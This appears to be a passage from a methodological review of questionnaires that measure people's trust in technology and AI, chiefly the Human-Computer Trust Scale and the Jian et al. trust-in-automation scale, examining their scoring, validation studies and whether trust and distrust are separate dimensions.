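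The loss of predictability is the most surprising because, as Gulati and colleagues recount, it was central to some of the earliest research on trust in machines, by Bonnie Muir in the 1980s. They suggested that Estonians were so used to official online services (nearly 95% declared their taxes online) that predicting what a service would do no longer affected how much they trusted it. They did not conclude that predictability is irrelevant everywhere. They explained the results for motivation and willingness in a similar way. This may be right, but they had no second country to compare with. The choice of respondents could also have contributed, since the analysis left out people who distrusted internet voting enough to avoid it. They attributed the result for reciprocity to the concept itself, which came from research on people who share knowledge with one another and did not suit a voter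 alone with a voting program.

*Doctoral thesis introduces a scale to measure human's trust in technology*, Tallinn University's press release about the thesis Gulati defended in 2020, reports that he next studied trust in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and identified four of the original seven factors. He then used design fiction, a technique in which researchers present an invented but plausible technology and ask people to respond to it. With two such scenarios, he arrived at three factors: competence, benevolence and perceived risk. The final scale had 12 statements. In the 2019 paper, Gulati and colleagues report testing its reliability and validity in samples of 118 and 183 people, and describe the work as the first to study trust through design fiction.

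This series of studies doesn't justify the university's claim, in its press release, that it identified the three factors "with a high degree of statistical certainty". Each study used a different technology and different respondents, so a factor could have dropped out because of the technology. Honesty, for example, might matter a great deal for a voting service and hardly at all for a voice assistant that sets timers. The samples were also smaller than the 200 to 300 people that Boateng and colleagues mention as a common rule for finding factors. The evidence for competence and benevolence is stronger, because both were significant in the voting study and remained at the end of the series.

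Current descriptions of the scale differ in the number of items. OECD's *Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS)*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes nine items and three factors. The other three of the 12 statements were probably general ones about trust, which researchers need as an outcome for the factors to predict but practitioners can leave out. The current version has a different set of nine items, which belong to four constructs, so "the nine-item HCTS" in a paper could refer to either set.

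### How risk and legal protection came in

Perceived risk was not one of the seven qualities, and the scale's developers give slightly different accounts of its origin. In *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025) explain that it combines two of the seven, willingness and honesty. In *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer Trust Scale*, Sousa, who also co-wrote the 2019 and 2025 papers, traces it to willingness and motivation.

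The 2025 account fits the definition better. Beltrão and colleagues take their idea of risk from research on online marketplaces, where risk meant a buyer's belief that they could lose out because a seller cheats or breaks a commitment. On that view, a buyer who thinks the seller is dishonest expects to be harmed and is less willing to go ahead, so a single construct might cover both honesty and willingness.

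The items are broader than the definition, though. Respondents rate how much they agree that using the system could have negative consequences and that interacting with it is risky, and neither item mentions cheating. A patient who thinks a symptom checker is honest might still agree with both, because it could miss her appendicitis. She might also see little risk in using a shopping app that she thinks is dishonest about its discounts. Honesty was one of only three qualities that predicted trust in the voting study, but the current scale has no item about it.

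Structural assurance comes from Harrison McKnight's research on online shopping, where it referred to the setting of a purchase. For example, someone with no opinion of an unknown shop may still buy from it because the card company refunds victims of fraud. According to Beltrão and colleagues, the developers included the construct in the model during early validation, removed it, and later restored it because they saw a gap in the scale when it came to AI. The law on AI was unsettled, and people's view of whether it protects them seemed likely to affect their trust.

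Structural assurance is a sensible addition for some systems. People whose faces a police camera scans have not chosen the software and cannot test it, so much depends on what the law allows the police to do with the result. Gulati and colleagues had noted a related gap in their voting study, where they did not ask people how much they trusted the government that ran the service. But structural assurance concerns a system's surroundings, so the same system can get a different score in a country with better courts. It also covers only perception. Beltrão and colleagues define it "regardless of the actual protection", so a user who wrongly believes that a regulator has approved a symptom checker will raise the checker's score.

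The scale had 11 items, including those for structural assurance. Beltrão and colleagues cut it to nine in 2025 after two items performed poorly in some of the five countries they surveyed.

### The nine items and the score

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) contains the current version of the scale, with instructions. Researchers fill in blanks in the statements with the system's name, its task and the type of technology. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

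| Construct | Statements in short form | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It is competent and effective at its task. It performs its role very well. | As answered |
| Perceived risk | Using it could have negative consequences. Interacting with it is risky. | Reversed |
| Benevolence | It will act in my best interest. It will do its best to help me. It is interested in my needs and preferences. | As answered |
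| Structural assurance | Legal and technological structures provided by the government protect me. I can trust it because regulations are robust and safe. | As answered |

Researchers reverse the two risk answers by subtracting them from 6. The trust score is the mean of all nine numbers:

trust score = [C₁ + C₂ + (6 − R₁) + (6 − R₂) + B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + S₁ + S₂] / 9

Here C stands for the competence answers, R for risk, B for benevolence and S for structural assurance. Under the instructions, researchers then calculate a separate mean for each construct.

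Suppose two patients, A and B, fill in the scale about the symptom checker. A is very impressed by its medical knowledge. She also thinks that a wrong answer could seriously harm her and that the program serves the insurer more than it serves her, though she is fairly confident that the law would protect her. B thinks the program is poor at its job but harmless and reasonably well-meaning, and he doubts that any law would protect him.

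| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Perceived risk, as answered | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Perceived risk, reversed | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Benevolence | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Structural assurance | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Sum after reversal | 26 | 26 |
| Trust score | 2.89 | 2.89 |

The two patients differ on every construct but get the same total score. To win A over, the developer would have to address the insurer's influence and what happens when the program is wrong, while to win B over it would have to make the program better at finding causes. Researchers who follow the instructions to the end will see this difference in the construct means (5, 1, 2 and 4 for A, against 2, 4, 3.33 and 2 for B), but anyone who reads only the total will miss it and would place both patients in the range that Beltrão and colleagues proposed in 2026 as "adequate" trust.

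The good alpha values in the two studies behind the 2026 paper (0.81 and 0.86) do not rule this out, as the earlier example of a twelve-item questionnaire showed.

The benevolence items can be read in more than one way. In Tallinn University's *Developing technologies that we can trust*, an interview about his thesis, Gulati said that benevolence "essentially means helpfulness". Patient A might well find the checker helpful, but the items are about her best interest and the program's interest in her needs, and she disagrees with them because of who pays for the program. Larasati and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing benevolence with helpfulness in their own scale, but as a result it has no item that would have detected A's suspicion.

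### What the average measures

In the studies used to develop the scale, trust was the outcome. Respondents rated the system's qualities and a few statements about trust itself, and the researchers calculated how well the ratings of its qualities predicted the trust ratings. In the 2025 version, the trust statements were that the respondent was willing to use the system, could rely on it for its task and could trust its outcomes. Practitioners who use the published scale leave these statements out and average the ratings of the system's qualities.

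This makes the total look more like an index than a scale, in Stefana and colleagues' terms. There is no strong reason for belief in legal protection to rise and fall with belief in a program's competence. Each may contribute to trust, and adding them up can still be useful, but then it matters how much each one counts. In the HCTS, this depends on the number of items. Benevolence has three items and makes up a third of the score, while the other constructs have two items each and make up 22% each.

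The 2025 revision removed one of the three competence items and one of the three risk items for statistical reasons, so these proportions do not come from a theory of trust. If every construct counted equally, patient A would score 3.00 and patient B 2.83.

That change is small, but weighting each construct by how well it predicts trust can make a much larger one. Beltrão and colleagues estimated such weights for facial recognition by the police. In Estonia they were 0.330 for competence, 0.162 for benevolence, 0.116 for (low) risk and 0.409 for structural assurance. The weighted average of each patient's construct means (dividing by the sum of the weights) is then 3.66 for A and 2.44 for B. In Brazil the weights were 0.145, 0.388, 0.243 and 0.244, in the same order, which give 2.67 for A and 2.98 for B. So A trusts the checker far more than B does on the Estonian weights, but somewhat less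 on the Brazilian ones.

This calculation is only an illustration, since the weights were estimated for another technology and apply to standardised scores, and the differences between the two countries were not statistically significant. This uncertainty is also the best argument for a plain average, because estimated weights vary from sample to sample and a practitioner with 60 responses would mostly be fitting noise. The choice of weights matters for people like A and B, but hardly matters for people whose answers to the four constructs are similar.

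Rating habits also affect the total, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The two reversed items, which are about risk, only partly correct for this because the other seven statements are favourable to the system. A respondent who strongly agrees with all nine scores 4.11, and one who strongly disagrees with all nine scores 1.89.

The second structural assurance item is also flawed. It begins with "I can trust" and then gives regulations as the reason, so a single answer has to cover both whether the respondent trusts the checker and why. A patient who trusts the checker because her doctor recommended it, and who knows nothing about the regulations, has no good answer. If she agrees, she endorses rules she has never heard of, but if she disagrees, the scale records less trust than she has.

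The item may also have made structural assurance look more important than it is. One of the three outcome statements in the 2025 study, that the respondent could trust the system's outcomes, is worded much like the item, and people tend to give similar answers to similar sentences. Structural assurance was the strongest predictor of trust in Estonia and Mongolia, but some of its predictive strength could be due to the shared wording.

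What the item is supposed to cover is also in some doubt. In the 2025 version, the reason for trusting was that AI *systems* are robust and safe, but in the 2026 instructions it is that the *regulations* are. A patient can easily believe one and not the other. The tests of the nine items in five countries used the older wording, so they are weaker evidence for the newer wording, which researchers will now copy from the instructions.

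### A contact-tracing app

Researchers have adapted the HCTS for several technologies. *A Trust Scale for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pinto, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) presents a Portuguese version for collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Sousa's study of HOIA, Estonia's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, gives the items and their loadings in full.

HOIA had about 250,000 downloads by mid-January 2021, but only 4.7% of the population used it that year. Sousa wanted to know whether the HCTS could measure people's trust in the app and help explain why so few used it. In April 2021, her co-author Tiina Kalju showed 78 people the official video about the app and then collected their answers, mainly through Facebook and other social networks. The questionnaire was in Estonian and used a seven-point scale, with three items on competence, three on benevolence, five on risk, two on reciprocity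 and three on trust in general.

The loadings were high for competence (0.87 to 0.90) and benevolence (0.78 to 0.91), and lower for risk (0.65 to 0.74). Together the four constructs accounted for 81% of the variance in trust. Competence was the strongest predictor, with a path coefficient of 0.495, followed by risk at −0.287 and reciprocity at 0.195. Benevolence was not a significant predictor (0.062), and Sousa left it out of the 13-item version she recommended.

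Sousa justified the small sample with a rule of thumb for PLS-SEM, ten respondents for each predictor of the outcome, which gives a minimum of 40. The rule does not account for the precision of the estimates. The standard deviation for the benevolence coefficient was 0.097, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.25. The true value could be zero or larger than the estimate for reciprocity, a construct Sousa kept. Benevolence also correlated at 0.75 with competence, and separating the effects of two constructs so closely related takes many more than 78 people.

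The constructs fail the Fornell-Larcker test on Sousa's own figures, although she reports that they passed. The square root of the AVE for trust was 0.789, below trust's correlation with competence (0.843). For risk it was 0.710, just below the size of risk's correlation with trust (−0.714). PLS-SEM makes this test easier to pass than a confirmatory factor analysis does, so the failure is stronger evidence that the constructs overlap. These respondents hardly distinguished between thinking that the app works and trusting it, so a high R² is to be expected.

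The sample was also unusual. Of the 78 respondents, 57 were women and 61 had downloaded the app, though 20 of those 61 had never opened it. These 20 and the 17 who had not downloaded the app probably based their answers mainly on the video. Sousa most wanted to understand the distrust of people who refused to use the app, but they were less likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

The study does provide a plausible list of things to fix. People who had not downloaded HOIA said that they did not understand how it worked and worried about their data, and some respondents wanted to know what they would gain from using it. These free answers gave a health ministry more to act on than the trust score did.

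### Measuring trust before there is a system

The developers present the HCTS as an approximate measure. Beltrão and colleagues describe it in their 2026 instructions as "quick-and-dirty", a phrase also used for the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that designers have used for decades to get a rough idea of how easy a product is to use. They recommend the HCTS for exploring how people see a technology in a given context at one moment, and tell researchers to look more closely at the constructs after calculating the total score.

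The HCTS's developers argue for it on largely practical grounds. Most trust questionnaires suit one kind of system, so researchers studying another kind have to write new items or alter old ones. The HCTS has blanks that researchers fill in for their own system. Its constructs come from an established theory of trust, so a low score on one of them can help researchers locate the problem. Because the items do not require any experience of the system, a team can use them before building anything. A hospital considering a symptom checker could show patients a short film about it, learn that they doubt their legal protection, and write better terms into the contract, which would be harder and more expensive after the purchase.

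According to Tallinn University, practitioners can also use the scale to compare two versions of a product, or several products. The university has developed an online platform for such surveys, TrustedUX, which automatically analyses the answers and draws charts. A team with only a week and no statistician may never do any trust research beyond this nine-question survey.

Asking about systems that people have not used also makes it easier to compare readiness to trust across countries, according to Beltrão and colleagues. They chose facial recognition for the 2025 study because no country had yet introduced it widely. With a familiar product, respondents would have drawn on experiences that differ between countries.

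But respondents without experience have to base their answers on something else. In the 2025 study, they watched a two-minute video with excerpts about Skynet, a Chinese surveillance system, and about the Metropolitan Police in London. The Chinese excerpt was about how the technology can improve safety, and the British one was about protecting citizens' privacy. Respondents then rated how competent such systems are at identifying dangerous individuals, which they could hardly have known. Their answers reflect the video and whatever they already thought about cameras, AI and the police, so a different video might have produced quite different competence scores.

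A system that exists only in a scenario also has no track record, so nobody can say whether people trust it too much. In his interview with Tallinn University, Gulati raised a similar worry about an app that looks reliable and is pleasant to use while it takes people's data. Users would probably rate such an app as competent, helpful and safe, giving it a high HCTS score.

The samples also limit what can be concluded. Sousa and Beltrão both recruited whoever was easy to reach, through social media, local institutions and their own networks. In the published peer reviews of the 2025 paper by Beltrão and colleagues, one referee objected that such samples may not represent the countries they come from. The referee also complained that Beltrão and colleagues had removed two weak items without asking whether the failures pointed to a conceptual problem in the scale. They accepted the point about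 samples, but argued that different items had failed in different countries, which suggested that people in those countries understood the scale differently and did not necessarily mean that its structure was wrong.

At least one of the two may have a conceptual explanation. The removed risk item was a statement that the respondent must be cautious when using the system. Someone who trusts a symptom checker may still agree with it because they think any sensible person should be careful with medical advice. The two remaining risk items may have the same ambiguity, since "there could be negative consequences" is true of almost any technology that matters.

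The HCTS would be more convincing as a tool for early design if its scores before use were known to predict trust afterwards. People in the voting and contact-tracing surveys answered only once, so the results can't show whether they do. A hospital could test this fairly cheaply by giving patients the nine items after the film and again after a month of using the checker.

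## Trust and distrust: one dimension or two

The HCTS has no items about distrust. A patient who thinks the symptom checker is lying to her can only disagree with statements such as one saying it will act in her best interest, which gives her a low trust score. A patient who has barely used the program and sees no reason to agree may get a similar score. Five of the TPA's twelve items are about distrust. Researchers disagree about whether these five measure the same attitude as the other seven, in reverse, or a second attitude that needs its own score.

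### From words to statements

Earlier researchers had based their questionnaires about trust in machines on theory, and their items differed because their theories did. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, began instead with the words that people associate with trust. (The 2000 journal article that introduced the TPA has the same title and reports the same work.) They also wanted to test the assumption in earlier questionnaires that distrust is the opposite of trust. One of them, Colin Drury, had worked on a study of sitting, which had suggested that comfort and discomfort involve different factors.

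The researchers began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust positively, negatively or not at all. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words. The researchers dropped words that most of the students found irrelevant, or that some found positive and others negative, and ended up with 96. But they kept words from earlier trust questionnaires even if, as with "familiarity", the students saw no connection with trust.

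Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. The researchers kept the 30 words with the strongest positive or negative relation to trust. Another 30 people then rated how similar the words were in each of the 435 possible pairs. One question was how similar "love" and "sneaky" were in relation to automated systems.

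A cluster analysis grouped the words by their similarity ratings. The software joins the most similar words first, then joins the resulting groups until all the words form a single tree. Researchers decide where to cut the tree, and a cut nearer the first joins gives more, smaller groups. Jian and colleagues chose a cut that gave about as many groups as a factor analysis of the earlier ratings had suggested. They got twelve groups and wrote a statement for each.

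| Item | Statement in short form | Words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is deceptive. | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony |
| 2 | It behaves in an underhanded way. | sneaky, steal |
| 3 | I am suspicious of its intent, action or output. | distrust, mistrust, suspicion |
| 4 | I am wary of it. | beware |
| 5 | Its action will have a harmful outcome. | cruel, harm |
| 6 | I am confident in it. | assurance, confidence |
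| 7 | It provides security. | security |
| 8 | It has integrity. | honor, integrity |
| 9 | It is dependable. | fidelity, loyalty |
| 10 | It is reliable. | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy |
| 11 | I can trust it. | entrust |
| 12 | I am familiar with it. | familiarity |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers who treat distrust as the opposite of trust reverse the answers to items 1 to 5 by subtracting them from 8, and then average all twelve. If T is a person's average on the seven trust items and D the average on the five distrust items before reversal, the result is:

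single score = [7 × T + 5 × (8 − D)] / 12

Other researchers leave the distrust items as they are and report T and D separately. As a result, the "TPA scores" that two papers report for the same system can measure different things.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, found that the scale's construction met only six of their thirteen criteria. Jian and colleagues had not defined trust, and they reported no test of reliability or validity. People had rated single words, and the reviewers found no sign that anyone had tested the statements before publication. The lack of testing matters for an item like "It is reliable", which represents a group of words that includes "friendship" and "love" but expresses neither idea.

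The reviewers also noticed that the published groups match the tree captioned as trust between people, not the one captioned as trust in machines. Someone probably swapped the captions, since the 1998 report's description of each tree fits the other one. If the captions are correct, the mismatch is a serious error. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making a system gradually worse and checking whether people's ratings fell along with their use of the system.

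### A correlation between words

The claim that trust and distrust are opposites comes from the ratings by the 120 students. Jian and colleagues averaged each word's ratings for how closely it related to trust and to distrust. Words with a high average for trust, such as "honesty", had a low one for distrust. The correlation between the two averages was −0.95 for automated systems and almost the same for trust between people and trust in general. They concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension and that a separate scale for distrust was unnecessary.

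This correlation is across words rather than people. Each student belonged to one of six groups, so none rated the words for both trust and distrust. The result shows that the two words are opposites in meaning, but not whether one person can trust and distrust the same system. "Strength" and "weakness" would probably produce a similar correlation, even though a symptom checker can have many of both.

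In 2008, Spain, Bustamante and Bliss examined people's answers to the actual TPA items. Their 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. According to Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Spain and colleagues compared models with a single factor, two unrelated factors and two correlated factors, and the last fitted best.

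Wright and colleagues then ran their own exploratory factor analysis on 503 questionnaires from six US Army experiments, in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. They also found two factors, one for items 1 to 5 and one for items 6 to 12. Because one experiment used the questionnaire 22 times, they repeated the analysis with only the first questionnaire from each of 91 people, and again found two factors. The correlations they published give a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.59 for all the questionnaires and 0.73 for the first ones, both low enough to treat the two groups of items as distinct.

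One of their rules for cleaning the data is questionable. They discarded a questionnaire as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers and at least four of the seven trust answers were the same number. Someone who answers 6 to nearly everything has contradicted herself if distrust is the opposite of trust, but may be sincere if it is not, so using the rule meant assuming an answer to the question they were studying. The rule also excludes anyone who answers 4 throughout, even though 4 is the midpoint and those answers are consistent whether or not distrust is the opposite of trust. They found two factors even though the rule should have made a single factor more likely.

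### Chatbots and cars

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test so far. They used four videos, which showed a chatbot working well, the chatbot failing, an automated car working well, and the car failing. Each of the 1,485 participants watched one video of each system, with one system working and the other failing. They filled in the TPA after each video, which gave 2,970 questionnaires for the confirmatory factor analysis.

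| | One factor | Two factors | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | Below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | At most 0.08 |
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | At least 0.95 |

The one-factor model failed on all three measures because it fitted the distrust items poorly. Its single factor mostly reflected the trust items, which had nearly the same loadings in the one-factor and two-factor models. The distrust items loaded much more strongly on a factor of their own. For example, "It behaves in an underhanded way" had a loading of 0.48 on the single factor and 0.68 on the distrust factor, so the share of the item's variance that the model explained doubled from 23% to 46%.

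The two-factor model fits clearly better than the one-factor model, but it may still not fit well. Its RMSEA is far above the criterion. Its CFI only just passes, and simulations suggest that the CFI cut-off should be stricter when items load as strongly as these do (four of the trust items had loadings of about 0.95). "It is dependable" and "It is reliable" mean almost the same, and Wright and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between them. Near-duplicates like these can cause misfit in any model that doesn't allow for them. Item 12, about familiarity, had the weakest loading of the twelve (0.49), which is not surprising, since a person can distrust a program because they know it well.

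The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues reported, but the two figures are not comparable, because the first is a correlation across people's scores and the second is across words. The −0.70 also partly reflects differences between the videos. Nearly everyone trusted the failing systems less and distrusted them more, which would produce a strong negative correlation even if people who watched the same video showed no such pattern. Removing this effect, using the published means and standard deviations, leaves a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, which means the two scores shared only about a fifth of their variance.

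Scores on a third questionnaire, which measures situational trust, correlated at 0.85 with the TPA's trust score and at −0.78 with its distrust score. The correlation with distrust was stronger than the one between the TPA's own trust and distrust scores. This would be hard to explain if distrust were a separate attitude that trust questionnaires miss.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging items 1 to 5, without reversing them, for a distrust score and items 6 to 12 for a trust score, and never combining the two. Both scores were reliable, with alphas of 0.88 for distrust and 0.94 for trust. The researchers had planned to test whether a single combined score was higher for the systems that worked, but dropped the test because the factor analysis did not support combining the items.

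### The same two factors, a different verdict

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) judged the single score more favourably in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They ran two studies with 270 Americans each, in which participants read a short story about an AI system they had supposedly used before. In the first study, the system was a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends mobile phone plans or an app for medical diagnosis, and it had performed either well or badly. In the bad version of the phone story, the assistant's top choice had poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months.

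The second study varied the system's integrity instead and replaced the medical app with one for booking flights. In the dishonest version of the phone story, the assistant listed plans from paying companies first without saying so, and the customer ended up with a more expensive plan than necessary.

McGrath and colleagues averaged all twelve items into one score, with an alpha of 0.94. The score was 1.6 to 2.3 points higher for the better system in all six comparisons. People who were more inclined to trust machines in general tended to give higher scores, though in the first study this was consistent only among those who had read about a system that performed well. Their inclination to trust other people made little difference to the scores in either study.

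They also asked whether participants would follow the system's recommendation. The version of the story, age, gender, education and readiness to trust together accounted for 32% to 64% of the variance in these intentions. Adding the trust score raised this to between 70% and 88%. However, participants rated their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, and people may not act on such intentions.

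Their factor analyses agree closely with those of Scharowski and colleagues. In the first study, an exploratory analysis gave two factors, with "I am wary of it" loading on both. In the second study, a two-factor model fitted better with this item among the distrust items (CFI = 0.96, RMSEA = 0.09) than among the trust items. They did not compare either version with a one-factor model.

McGrath and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the TPA is "fit to measure the concept of trust", while Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using a single score. Part of McGrath and colleagues' reasoning is weak. They took the high alpha as a sign that the items measure something similar, but alpha can be just as high when there are two factors. They also suggested that a more general trust factor might underlie both factors. This is possible, but it can't be tested with only two factors,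 because a model with the general factor would fit exactly as well as one in which the two factors correlate.

The better defence of their conclusion is that the two teams asked different questions. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the score rises when a system deserves more trust and whether it predicts what trust should predict. Scharowski and colleagues asked whether the pattern of answers justifies adding them into a single score. A school exam that combines marks for mathematics and reading may rank pupils sensibly and predict their later grades, even though it measures two abilities. The combined mark would mislead only a teacher who wants to know what a pupil needs help with.

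The single score worked so well in these studies partly because of the systems they compared. A car that nearly hits a pedestrian gives people less reason to trust it and more reason to distrust it. So does an assistant that hides its sponsors, especially since the customer in that story also got a worse deal. When trust and distrust move in opposite directions, reverse-scoring one and adding it to the other captures both changes. Neither team tested a system that would raise both trust and distrust.

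### The three-item version

McGrath and colleagues also developed a short form, because twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly when researchers want to follow trust during a task. They chose three items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with intentions: "I am confident in it", "It is reliable" and "I can trust it". Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, used the phone-plan stories again. In each study, half the participants filled in the full scale and half filled in the short form.

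| Version of the story | Average score, twelve items | Average score, three items |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Good performance | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Low integrity | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| High integrity | 4.79 | 5.30 |

The short form separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale, and models that included it explained more of the variance in intentions (85% versus 80% in the first of these studies, and 88% versus 76% in the second). McGrath and colleagues point out that it detected the assistant's dishonesty as well as the full scale did, although none of its three items mentions honesty.

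All three items in the short form come from the trust factor, so the form is close to a shorter version of the trust score that Scharowski and colleagues recommend. It avoids the problem of adding trust and distrust together by leaving distrust out, but a team using it would not find out whether its users were suspicious of the system or merely unimpressed.

Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable either. The assistant that performed badly scored about 0.8 points lower on the short form, probably because people are more reluctant to call a bad system deceptive or harmful than to say they don't trust it. The data from Scharowski and colleagues show the same tendency. Their failing chatbot had an average trust score of 2.00, while its average distrust score was 4.81, which becomes 3.19 when reversed. The reversed distrust average was about a point higher than the trust average in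 all four of their groups, so including the distrust items would raise the overall score in each one.

### Three patients with a score of 4

Suppose three patients fill in the TPA about the symptom checker. The first has no strong feelings about it. The second thinks the program is good at finding causes but suspects that the insurer behind it wants to keep people out of hospital. The third installed it yesterday and has not used it, so she sees little reason to trust or distrust it.

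| Patient | Trust (T) | Distrust (D) | Distrust reversed | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no strong feelings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Impressed but suspicious | 5 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Has not used it yet | 2 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

For the second patient, the calculation is (7 × 5 + 5 × 2.6) / 12 = 48 / 12 = 4. The single score is exactly at the midpoint for all three, so it doesn't show how they differ, just as the HCTS total didn't for patients A and B.

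The short form would separate them, with scores of about 4, 5 and 2 if they answered the trust items evenly. But it would rank the suspicious patient as the most trusting of the three, and her score would not show her suspicion.

Nobody knows how common such patients are. If trust and distrust correlated at −0.95 across people, patients like the second and third would be very rare, and a single score would lose almost no information. At −0.46, many people should have unusual combinations of trust and distrust scores. The rest of the dispute is about whether these people really hold both attitudes or have only answered two kinds of item differently.

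### The case for two attitudes

The theoretical case for two attitudes is older than the TPA and comes from work on trust between people. According to Scharowski and colleagues, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in the 1970s that trust and distrust are two ways of coping with an uncertain world. Someone who trusts disregards possible bad outcomes and takes a risk, whereas someone who distrusts keeps those outcomes in mind and tries to guard against them. A patient who merely lacks trust in the symptom checker might ignore it, while one who distrusts it might warn her family, read the privacy policy or check every answer with a pharmacist.

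Luhmann also thought distrust is the more emotional of the two. The management researchers Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies developed this idea in 1998, linking trust with hope, faith and confidence, and distrust with fear, scepticism and cynicism. On their account, a lack of trust is not distrust, because a lack of hope is not fear. They described four types of relationship, depending on whether trust and distrust are each high or low.

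Scharowski and colleagues apply the four types to a chatbot. New users neither trust nor distrust it much. Users who have seen it write excellent poems may trust it highly, while those misled by its false references to scientific papers may distrust it. Someone with both experiences might use it for poems but check every reference. Scharowski and colleagues think this combination of high trust and high distrust may be the most desirable of the four.

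The example is weak evidence for two dimensions because the person trusts the chatbot to do one thing and distrusts it to do another, which is possible even if trust and distrust are perfect opposites. She would be near the top of a single scale if asked about poems and near the bottom if asked about references. Her mixed answers would come from a question that is too general, the problem Mayer and colleagues raised when they said one must ask what a person is trusted to do. The new user is a better example because her low trust and low distrust can both concern the same task.

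Theorists disagree about whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two. In a longer version of their paper, Scharowski and colleagues quote a 2001 claim that "most trust theorists now agree" that the two are separate. But Rusk wrote in *Trust and distrust scale development* (2018) that decades of research had produced no consensus on how to define or measure them. Research on AI has mostly avoided the issue. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust.

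Scharowski and colleagues also asked participants to report their mood after each video. If distrust were trust in reverse, the two scores should correlate equally strongly with mood, in opposite directions. Instead, positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative mood at 0.46 with distrust but only −0.32 with trust. They take this as support for Lewicki and colleagues.

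A simpler explanation is that some people choose higher numbers than others on any scale that runs up to "extremely", as both the TPA and the mood questionnaire do. They report more trust, more distrust, more enthusiasm and more distress, which makes the positive correlations stronger and the negative ones weaker. This tendency would produce the pattern in the data even if trust and distrust were one attitude.

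### When the wording makes the factor

The same habit can produce a factor. If people think equally well of the symptom checker but differ in how readily they say yes, those who say yes readily will agree both that it is reliable and that they are wary of it. Answers to the favourable statements then rise together, as do answers to the unfavourable ones, but the two sets move in opposite directions once the researcher reverses the scores for the unfavourable statements. Careless reading has a similar effect, because someone who misses that a statement is unfavourable answers it as if it were favourable. In both cases, factor analysis will tend to find one factor for each kind of wording.

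Both teams acknowledge this. McGrath and colleagues write that they can't rule it out. Scharowski and colleagues note that researchers who found the same problem in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites advised against treating the extra factor as real. They reply that those researchers had no theoretical reason to expect two factors, whereas Luhmann, Lewicki and others had given one for distrust long before anyone analysed the TPA. They add that researchers have to use theory, not statistics, to decide how many dimensions a construct has.

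A good theory makes it more plausible that distrust is a separate attitude, but it does not show that the TPA's five distrust items measure it. Every distrust item is unfavourable to the system and every trust item is favourable, so no analysis of the twelve answers can separate the effect of the attitude from that of the wording, however many people fill in the scale.

The two groups of items also differ in subject. Most of the distrust items concern bad intentions or harm, and most of the trust items concern how well the system works. The second factor might therefore reflect character rather than distrust or wording. The existing data help a little in testing this, because one favourable item, "It has integrity," is about character. If subject matter explained the factors, this item should load on the same factor as the items about deception and underhandedness.

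In the correlations published by Wright and colleagues, the integrity item correlates 0.76 on average with the other trust items and only 0.38 with the reversed distrust items. This counts against the explanation that trust and distrust items separate because of their subject matter, and leaves wording and distrust itself as the main candidates. However, this is only one item, and people rating a vehicle or a chatbot may take "integrity" to mean that it is sound and unlikely to break.

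### The order of the items

The TPA's items may also raise scores. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version of the questionnaire biases answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unchanged.

The fixed order of the items is a plausible cause, since all five distrust items come before the trust items. A respondent first considers whether the symptom checker is deceptive, underhanded and harmful. These are strong accusations against a program that has only given poor advice, so she will probably reject them. After rejecting all five distrust items, she may rate the program's reliability more generously than she would have at the start.

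When a researcher only compares two systems, the bias arguably affects both scores and largely cancels out. It is unlikely to explain why the working chatbot scored more than two points higher on trust than the failing one. The bias matters more when someone reads an average of 4.8 as a sign that users trust a product, because part of that score may come from the questionnaire. Presenting the items in random order would spread any effect of order evenly across them, but it would also make the scores harder to compare with those from earlier studies.

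A bias that raised everyone's answers by the same amount would not create a second factor, because it would leave the correlations between items unchanged. It could contribute to one only if some people were much more susceptible to it than others. Even so, the distrust items differ from the trust items in wording, subject and position, so a study that changed only one of these would leave the other two as possible explanations.

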